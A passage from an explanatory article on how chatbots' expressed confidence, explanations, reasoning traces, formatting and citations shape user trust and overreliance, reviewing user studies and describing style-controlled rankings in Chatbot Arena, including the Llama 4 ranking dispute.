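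*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger test, covering 16 models and 10 sets of questions, including mathematics and science. Average faithfulness scores were between 0.36 and 0.54 without instructions, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the instruction that worked best on each set. Two methods designed to align a model's confidence with its accuracy lowered scores to between 0.10 and 0.29. Instructions telling the model to reflect on its own confidence before answering helped most, raising faithfulness by up to 61%. In 83% of comparisons, human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a plain instruction to hedge.

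However, a model can raise its score by hedging more everywhere, as well as by hedging in the right places. A model that introduced every answer with "it could go either way, but" would have a constant decisiveness of 0.5. The gap between its decisiveness and its confidence would be 0.5 when its confidence was 0 or 1, and zero when its confidence was 0.5. The average gap would be 0.25, giving the model a score of 0.75, better than the best average that Liu and colleagues obtained with ordinary instructions. Yet readers could not tell from its hedges which answers to doubt.

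A correlation between confidence and decisiveness avoids this problem because it stays at zero if the wording never varies. Liu and colleagues calculated it across their sets of questions, and for 14 of the 16 models it was below 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models generally did not sound more decisive on the material where they were more confident.

This may judge the models by human habits of speech. A model might use "perhaps" where a person would say "almost certainly", and a reader could learn what it means by each phrase if it were consistent. Liu and Cohan (2026) checked this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They calculated each model's average internal confidence when it used a given phrase, then tested how well that average predicted its confidence on other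 questions.

GPT-5's phrases predicted its confidence with an average error of 0.11 on new questions of the same type, but 0.26 on questions from another set. Within any one set, average confidence differed little from phrase to phrase. Most models' phrases ranked in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded these, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. For these models, the presence of a hedge was much more informative than its wording, so readers who notice only whether a model hedges may not be missing much.

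Part of the difficulty is choosing the words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, lists of probabilities from a simulated prediction and asked for the best description on a scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The task did not require the models to assess their own confidence. They mostly chose the same phrase when given the same numbers, but their choices did not reliably follow the size of the probabilities, even when the researchers supplied summary figures.

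### Less trust or better judgement

A sceptic could object that doubtful wording reduces overreliance only by lowering trust in everything. In the invented table of ten answers, polished wording raised a reader's confidence in every answer by 20 points. Hedging every answer might simply remove those points, so that the reader would accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

The objection is correct about some hedges, as another invented example shows. A chatbot gives 100 answers, and 70 are right. Readers accept 90% of its plain answers and 50% of its hedged ones.

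| Hedging | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 |
| Half of the right and half of the wrong answers | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 |
| 25 right and 25 wrong answers | 53 of 70 | 17 of 30 |

Both hedging chatbots hedge 50 times, and readers accept 70 answers from each. One hedges half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. This lowers the false positive rate from 90% to 70%, but it lowers acceptance of right answers by just as much, so 70% of the accepted answers are still right. The chatbot in the last row hedges most of its wrong answers and about a third of its right ones, and 76% of its accepted answers are right.

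The effect of hedging also depends on what readers do with the answers they reject. Compared with no hedging, the evenly spread hedges lead readers to reject 14 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. If readers look up those 20 elsewhere, they end up with more right answers than they would have had without hedging only if the other source is right more than 70% of the time. With the better-placed hedges, they reject 10 more of each, and the threshold falls to 50%.

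A fall in overreliance alone therefore does not answer the objection, because it occurs in both cases. Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy rose, so doubting the search engine helped on their questions. But because the search engine was fictional, the researchers rather than a model decided which answers expressed doubt. In an experiment that also varied the length of explanations, Steyvers and colleagues found that wording matched to a model's own confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

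For real chatbots, the benefit depends on whether they tend to hedge when they are wrong. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee this, because a model that gives the same false answer 20 times has full internal confidence, so it would be faithful if it sounded certain. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared wording directly with correctness. They had people rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, then used the ratings to train a small program that scores a sentence's confidence. The ratings are averages, and individual readers can differ widely. Tao and colleagues note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%. Displaying a percentage beside the answer would avoid this ambiguity.

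They measured calibration and discrimination separately. Their measure of discrimination was the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, with a refusal to answer counted as zero confidence. A model whose wording carries no information about whether its answers are right would score 50%. The first reader in the table of ten answers would score 76%, because that reader rated the right answer higher in 19 of 25 pairs.

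On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, many models' discrimination was near 50% by default. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised it from 62% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 50% to 66% for the open model gpt-oss-20b. A uniform drop in confidence would not produce these gains, although some of them may come from refusals rather than hedges. Llama 4 Maverick's results look more like a uniform drop. The instruction reduced the average gap between its expressed confidence and its accuracy from 58 points to 43, but its discrimination rose only from 50% to 57%, so a reader could still barely tell which answers to doubt. GPT-5 hardly changed on either measure.

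Training can teach a model to express doubt without being asked. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on sentences whose wording matched how consistent the model's own answers were. With no instruction to hedge, its discrimination rose from 48% to 58% on SimpleQA and from 50% to 73% on a second set of factual questions. Training on human ratings may have the opposite effect, because raters have tended to prefer assertive text.

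## Length, explanations and displayed reasoning

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and some also display the working that came before the answer. Reasons are more than a surface cue because they contain further claims that a reader can check. But they also make the answer longer, and a reader may find them reassuring without checking them.

### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

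Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

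Researchers looked for two gaps between a model's confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely each matches the model's accuracy. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

To measure calibration, they sorted answers into bands by confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum over the bands of (share of all answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

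Suppose a reader is 90% confident in half the answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in the other half, of which 50% are right. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The discrimination score, like Tao and colleagues', is the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one.

In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so their answers were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

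| Model and questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 78% | 59% |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers' main error was overconfidence. On the trivia questions, they were almost as well calibrated as the model but still far worse at telling which answers were right. The explanations gave readers little of the usable information the models had about their own errors. These models are now several generations old, so the gaps may be larger or smaller today.

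The second experiment, with 179 people, crossed three levels of expressed certainty with three answer lengths. Each answer opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure" or a similar phrase. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest answers had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

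Expressed certainty strongly affected readers' confidence, as the experiments on hedges would suggest. Longer explanations also raised confidence, which was lowest with no explanation, higher with a short one and highest with a long one. They did not make readers better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on it as if it had one.

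In a hypothetical example, a reader judges four answers, first without reasons and then with one of two kinds of long explanation. The reader's confidence can rise while their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones stays the same, or the reverse can happen.

| Answer | In fact | No reasons | Long and merely persuasive | Long and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 70% | 85% | 85% |
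| B | wrong | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| C | right | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| D | wrong | 40% | 55% | 25% |

The persuasive explanations raise the reader's confidence in every answer by the same amount, as polish did in the table of ten answers. Average confidence rises from 55% to 70%, but the reader is still more confident in the right answer than the wrong one in only three of the four possible pairs. The informative explanations leave average confidence at 55% but make the reader more confident in the right answer in all four pairs. The readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study behaved more like the reader in the persuasive column.

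But their experiment may have hidden a small benefit of explanations. They varied the expressed certainty independently of whether the answer was right, so "I am sure" could introduce a wrong answer as easily as a right one. That would have shifted readers' confidence regardless of accuracy, which may be why discrimination was lower than in the first experiment. The models also wrote the long and short explanations separately, so a long one could contain more arguments as well as more words. Some explanations were odd; for example, a short one cast doubt on A, the correct answer, and ended by giving D as correct.

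The researchers then selected the judgements in which the expressed certainty matched the model's own confidence. Among these, discrimination was between 65% and 69%, and calibration error was lower than in the first experiment for all three models. They chose the boundaries between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data, which slightly inflates the figures. But for GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 65% across all the boundaries they tried.

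Being better able to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones didn't lead people to better answers of their own. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose an answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people could tell which answers to doubt, but they had no better source to consult.

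Longer text may not always make errors harder to catch. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge 15 GPT-5 replies to critical-thinking questions, none longer than 150 words, after planting a false conclusion in seven of them. They estimated that people recognised a wrong reply 54% of the time when it was of medium length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. But the margins of error are wide, at 36% to 71% for medium replies and 17% to 49% for long ones. The researchers also sorted existing replies by length instead of writing each at three lengths. With only seven wrong replies, one easy question could have produced the higher rate for medium replies.

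### Explanations, links and contradictions

People may feel confident in an answer without acting on it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured reliance in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, a fictional model called Theta gave a right or wrong answer, with or without a one-paragraph explanation and with or without three links to sources. Everyone saw each of the eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time, but nobody learned this until the end.

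| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Agreement rates would probably differ for ordinary questions.

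Without links, explanations raised people's agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by nearly 5. People rated the quality of Theta's justification almost the same whether its answer was right (5.52 on a seven-point scale) or wrong (5.51). When the answer was wrong, an explanation also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

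More reliance can improve accuracy when a model is usually right. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had still agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates, explanations would have raised their accuracy from about 63% to 72%. They would have accepted more of its correct answers, but also more of its errors.

Links worked differently. Shown without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Yet 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a link and 24% if they hadn't, though those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also real and mostly accurate, and a chatbot that invents its sources wouldn't offer the same help.

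By chance, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. This suggests that some readers used the explanations to catch errors, but only three questions had contradictions, and they may have been easier in other ways.

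### Reasoning traces and false trust

Many recent models write a long passage of intermediate text before they answer. This passage is called a *reasoning trace* when the user can see it. Kim and colleagues obtained the explanations in their study differently, by telling a model which answer to defend. A trace seems to show how the model reached its answer, but researchers have found that traces don't always reflect the computation that produced the answer. A trace also takes time to appear, and this delay may separately affect trust.

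Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested both kinds of text in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited 125 people with a high-school education, who knew some science but would struggle with the test problems. These came from a very competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, each with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a model whose reasoning traces are public. Four of the answers were right. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

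Five groups of 25 saw different material. One saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation that a different model wrote afterwards to defend the answer, or an explanation of why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong. The summaries resemble what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users in place of the raw trace.

The researchers define *false trust* as the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the user judged it correct:

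false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

This is not the false positive rate, whose denominator is all the wrong answers, and the two can move in opposite directions.

| Material shown with the answer | Right answers judged correct | Wrong answers judged correct (false positive rate) | All answers judged correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 47.3% |
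| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Explanation written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 40.9% |

False trust is hard to interpret without the share of all answers that people judged correct. Someone who accepts only one answer, and is right to, has a false trust of zero but has rejected almost all the useful answers. False trust can also fall while people accept more wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, people who saw only the answers accepted about 57, of which 27 were wrong. Those who also saw an explanation written afterwards accepted 66, of which 29 were wrong. Their false trust was lower because they accepted about seven more correct answers and only two more wrong ones.

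False trust also depends on how accurate the model is. If the model were right 90% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates seen in the experiment, false trust would fall from 47% to about 9% for bare answers. A figure from an experiment where half the answers are wrong is therefore a poor estimate of how often users of a more accurate chatbot believe something false.

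Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and explanations written afterwards are persuasive but not informative. Their figures support this only in part. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people got better at telling the two apart. Explanations raised acceptance of both, but more so for right answers. The group that saw only answers had the highest false trust of all. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that these people knew too little to judge a bare answer, but this implies that the other groups got some information from what they read.

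People who saw two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they also accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation. This is promising, but each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so a gap of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be chance. Acceptance of wrong answers was only 7 points lower with two-sided explanations than with none.

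Participants were poor judges of whether a text showed the model's actual reasoning. They said the text helped them understand how the model reached its answer for 83% of the explanations that another model wrote afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the actual traces. They judged the answer correct 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't, but their judgements were more accurate when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning.

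### When an explanation exposes an error

One reply to these findings is that an explanation should expose errors to anyone able to follow it, because it gives them something to check. Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that explanations are useful only so far as they let a person verify the answer. On this view, whether an explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning matters less than whether a person can use it to check the answer. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

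*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats readers as weighing the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. In a study of 340 people, explanations made no difference to overreliance on an easy task but reduced it on harder ones. Two further studies, with 340 and 286 people, found a larger reduction when the explanations were easier to understand. Overreliance also fell when participants earned more for accurate answers.

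School mathematics nearly meets these conditions. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to check solutions to word problems and find the faulty step in any that were wrong. People detected 73.5% of the errors with ordinary text and 85.6% with a diagram that linked each quantity to the next. They also took about seven seconds less per problem with the diagram. The steps were the same in both formats, so making the reasoning easier to follow helped people find mistakes.

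Kim and colleagues' participants did far worse, answering correctly only 17% of the time when a wrong answer came with an explanation and no links. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A reader can check a multiplication by redoing it, but can't tell from a paragraph about lungs and skin which contains more water. Zhou and colleagues also told people to look for errors, and nine-tenths of the solutions in their collection had one. Ordinary users get no such instruction and meet errors less often.

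The type of error also matters. In the moral-reasoning experiment by Park and colleagues, people caught far fewer of the missing steps than of the contradictions and invented details. To notice a missing step, a reader has to work out what should have been there. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in reasoning that six models had written without planted errors. People who overlooked an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

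Explanations can also weaken people's ability to tell a model's accurate predictions from its inaccurate ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the model's predictions relied more on the accurate ones than on the inaccurate ones. Adding explanations increased reliance overall, and at least as much on inaccurate predictions as on accurate ones. It did not make people's decisions meaningfully more accurate. Fewer people were more accurate than the model when the explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent.

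An explanation may not help even a reader who can follow it, because a capable reader may not need it. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test judged a model's answers to competition-style mathematics problems, sometimes with its reasoning shown. The reasoning neither helped nor clearly harmed them, as they judged 83.6% of the answers accurately without it and 80.9% with it, a difference of about four judgements out of 152.

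Three language models acting as raters did benefit from seeing the reasoning, which raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. But they also reached 85% with the answer alone if they could work through the problem before judging, so the explanation mostly replaced reasoning they could have done themselves.

Palod and colleagues' results loosely fit this pattern. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone and 59% with a trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80% with the answer alone and 64% with a trace. The second comparison is very unreliable because few people claimed to know the answers, and some of the percentages for this group are consistent with as few as 11 or 13 judgements.

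Raw traces are also hard to follow. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites one small model whose traces averaged more than 15,000 words or word pieces per mathematics question. In the paper's own study, 18 people described a model's strategy more accurately, and with less effort, from a structured visual display than from the raw text. However, readers who understand a strategy may still miss a mistake in it.

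More accurate models don't necessarily write explanations that are easier to check. Zhu and colleagues measured how well raters judged answers after reading the reasoning. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a rater who accepts everything gets 50% even if the model is right 90% of the time. It also gives equal weight to answers that are easy and hard to judge without the reasoning. They compared seven models on five sets of questions, using language models as raters for this part. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. That may be partly because a strong model's remaining errors are on harder questions.

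Adding new information improved the scores, but rewording the explanations or adjusting their expressed confidence did not. For mathematics, the researchers had a model compare its solution with its other attempts at the same problem and rewrite the explanation to show any disagreement. For factual questions, they had to use an outside fact-check, because the model's own text did not contain the information a reader would need to catch the error.

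## Formatting, citations and the correction of rankings for style

A chatbot can also change how an explanation looks without changing its reasoning. Many answers have headings, bulleted lists, key terms in bold and sometimes emojis. Numbered steps are easier to follow than a dense paragraph, and headings help readers find the part they need. But headings also suggest that the writer understands the whole subject, and an answer formatted this way looks like a manual or a consultant's report, which people usually prepare with some care.

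A language model can produce the same formatting without such care. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics, then repeated the requests with an instruction to write only in flowing prose. The instruction eliminated headings, lists and bold text from eleven models' essays and left only a trace in the twelfth's. Freeburg suggests that models learn this formatting from websites such as GitHub, where people write in *markdown*, a notation that marks headings and lists with keyboard characters. In this account, training on human ratings then strengthens the tendency. A small Llama model that had only been through pretraining used 28 markdown features in ten samples, which supports the first part of the explanation.

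### Votes by people and verdicts by models

Much of the evidence on formatting comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the winning and losing answers in almost 50,000 of these votes. The winners averaged 192 words and the losers 160. Winners also more often contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but people showed no clear preference for emojis or links. These are only correlations, and models that give better answers may also format them more.

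To isolate the effect of formatting, the researchers removed one feature at a time from answers that had it and used language models to judge 200 pairs of versions for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with a list 76%, with ties counted as half. A judge unaffected by formatting would score about 50%. Results differed for other judges. ArmoRM, an open model, chose bold text 98% of the time but links only 27%, so a model's verdict is a poor guide to what people would prefer.

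Zhang and colleagues also give two examples in which formatting reversed GPT-4's ranking of two answers. The first question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 ranked the answer with the more rigorous notation higher until the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold. The second question was who will speak the last word at the end of the world. Adding bold text and a list to the shallower answer made GPT-4 rank it above the more thoughtful one.

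Formatting can therefore lift a weaker answer above a stronger one, at least when GPT-4 is the judge. Neither example shows a wrong answer overtaking a right one, because both answers about the shadow gave the correct length, about 148.5 metres, and the question about the last word has no correct answer. Two chosen examples also can't show how often such reversals happen.

Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, came closer to testing errors against style. They had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers, and found that the judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. But brevity and bad grammar are different from plain formatting. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a separate paper, concerns only models as judges and reports that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well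 a model behaves.

There is little direct evidence that formatting makes people think an answer is more *accurate*. Someone who votes for the tidier of two answers may think it is more likely to be right, or may believe both equally and find the tidier one easier to use, and the vote doesn't show which. A better test would show people the same right and wrong answers with and without formatting, and ask how likely each is to be correct. The experiments on coloured statements suggest that easier reading alone would have a small effect, but they didn't test whether people trust an answer more because it looks like a professional document.

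### Relevant and random citations

A citation normally gives readers a way to check an answer, but a citation to an irrelevant page only looks like support. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant citations are enough to raise trust.

In March 2024, researchers had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. The researchers gave some participants addresses from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, and gave others addresses drawn at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions.

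Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. People trusted answers less when the citations were random than when they were relevant. The researchers conclude that even random citations raised trust, but they describe only one direct comparison between random citations and none, and it covers only answers whose citations people had checked. Those answers had an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not statistically significant.

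The conclusion is still plausible for answers whose citations people didn't check. A random citation looks the same as a relevant one to someone who never moves the mouse over the number, so it should raise trust by about as much. People checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%, and more than half of the people who saw citations never checked any. The researchers counted seeing the address as a check, so even fewer people may have read the cited page.

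Participants had less trust in the answers they checked. This doesn't establish that checking reduced their trust, because they chose which answers to check and may have picked ones they already doubted. Both explanations could be true, since an irrelevant web address would give a doubtful reader another reason to distrust the answer.

The experiment has two other limitations. Answers with citations took slightly longer to appear because of the web search, and the delay could have affected trust. The researchers also did not vary whether the answers were right, so the results don't show whether random citations lead people to accept more errors. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues with the fictional model Theta, links to real and mostly accurate pages made people less likely to agree with wrong answers. A random link can't help people spot errors, but it may raise trust as much as an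 accurate one among people who don't open it.

### How a ranking corrects for style

Developers and customers use rankings based on arena votes to compare models. If voters favour long, heavily formatted answers, a model can move up the ranking by changing its style. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, described *style control*, a way to estimate and remove this advantage. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

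The method extends the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of paired contests into scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB + β·(zA − zB))

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that a voter prefers model A's answer to model B's, and θA and θB are the strengths of the two models. Each z is a list of numbers describing one answer's style, such as its length and how many headings it has. β is a list of weights, one for how strongly each feature sways voters. The dot means to multiply each difference in style by its weight and add up the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts the total into a probability. A total of zero gives 50%, and larger totals give higher probabilities.

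Without the style term, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A computer finds the strengths and weights that make the recorded votes most likely, then ranks the models by θ. With the style term, θ estimates how well a model would do if its answers had the same measured style as its opponents'.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Models A and B meet in 1,000 battles. Their answers are equally long in 200 of them, and in the other 800, B's answer is long and A's is short.

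| Battles | Number | Won by A | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers equally long | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| B's answer longer | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 430 | 43% |

The ordinary model uses only the last row. A wins 43% of the battles, so θA − θB = ln(0.43/0.57) ≈ −0.28, and B ranks higher.

In the corrected version, z is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. When the answers are equally long, the style term is zero, so σ(θA − θB) must be 0.55, which gives θA − θB = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. When B's answer is longer, zA − zB is −1, and σ(0.20 − β) must be 0.40. Then 0.20 − β ≈ −0.41, so β ≈ 0.61. Model A now ranks higher because it wins more often than B when their answers are equally long.

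The first row is essential because, if B's answers had been longer in every battle between the two models, the votes from those battles alone could not have separated B's strength from the appeal of length. The weight for length would then have to be estimated from battles involving other models.

LMSYS measures differences in proportion to the size of the two answers. For length, it uses (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), then rescales the result. A gap of 20 words is therefore large between answers of 20 and 40 words, at 0.33 before rescaling, but tiny between answers of 500 and 520, at 0.02. The group fitted the model with length alone, with formatting alone and with both, and obtained these weights:

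| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Length matters far more than the other style features. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer would win about 56% of the time against an equally strong model, while an answer with one unit more lists would win less than 51% of the time. The weight on lists falls by nearly three-quarters once the statistical model includes length. Much of the apparent preference for lists in arena votes may therefore be a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain more lists.

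These effects are modest, but the correction changed the 2024 ranking considerably. Correcting for both length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first. Correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus to 8th, compared with 14th for length alone. A small style weight can move a model several places if the model's style is unusual or its rivals have similar scores.

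AlpacaEval, another ranking, has used a similar correction for length. It compares each model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4 is also the judge. In the results that Zhang and colleagues collected, the answers GPT-4 preferred were 36% longer on average than those it rejected. The gap in the human votes was 20%, although the requests and answers were different. The length-controlled version estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the ones it competes with. It uses

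tanh((length A − length B) / s)

where s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off towards 1 and −1, so an enormous difference counts for little more than a large one. Because GPT-4 does the judging, the correction removes GPT-4's preference for length, which may be stronger or weaker than a person's.

### When style helps the reader

Style control can also penalise a model for being helpful. Suppose model B's answers in the example are longer because they include a worked step that readers need. The votes could be the same, and the calculation would still attribute B's advantage to length and rank A first. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives a similar case, in which explaining the reasoning makes an answer both longer and better. It proposed randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

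Layout can also help readers. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues studied mathematical solutions and found that people caught more errors when a diagram presented the same steps. A ranking that included diagrams among its style terms would remove any credit that a model earned from voters for using them.

Users sometimes ask for a particular style. In 2025, Arena extended its correction to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each chatbot's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is probably because some users make requests such as "Roast me". A polite, neutral reply would be a worse answer to that request.

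The correction also misses any style it doesn't measure. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to recognise which of four models had written an answer. It was right 96% of the time on ordinary answers and 91% of the time after they told the models to use plain text without formatting. Much of what makes a model recognisable is therefore its choice of words, and if voters like that choice, the ordinary style terms leave the advantage in θ.

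The value of θ doesn't measure accuracy either. A voter who doesn't notice that an answer is wrong may prefer it to a correct answer of the same length and layout, and that vote would count towards the model's strength even after the correction.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 family of models and promoted its high ranking in the arena. The version voters had seen, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the downloadable model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had appeared in the arena.

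Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the model as experimental and that the arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. LMArena replied, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles for the public to inspect and promised to add the downloadable version to the ranking. That version scored below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

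The Decoder reported that the experimental version of Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth with style control on. It was still well above the version that people could download, so length and formatting seem to account for only part of the gap between the two. Tone and emojis may account for some of the rest, since the experimental version was among the models that dropped when Arena also corrected for those. The two versions may also have differed in the quality of their answers, but the rankings can't show whether they did.

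Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy page *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, restricts the ranking to models generally available to the public. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that enters a model before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until Arena can retest it.

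Style control has also become routine. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, lists the style-controlled version as the default view of the main text ranking as of October 2026. Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, included style control in its own public ranking, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

The correction does not suit every kind of answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default for chatbots that search the web, because it had noticed that style affected those votes differently and wanted to study how. In May 2026, Arena added two terms to the formula for battles that begin partway through an ordinary chat, because voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

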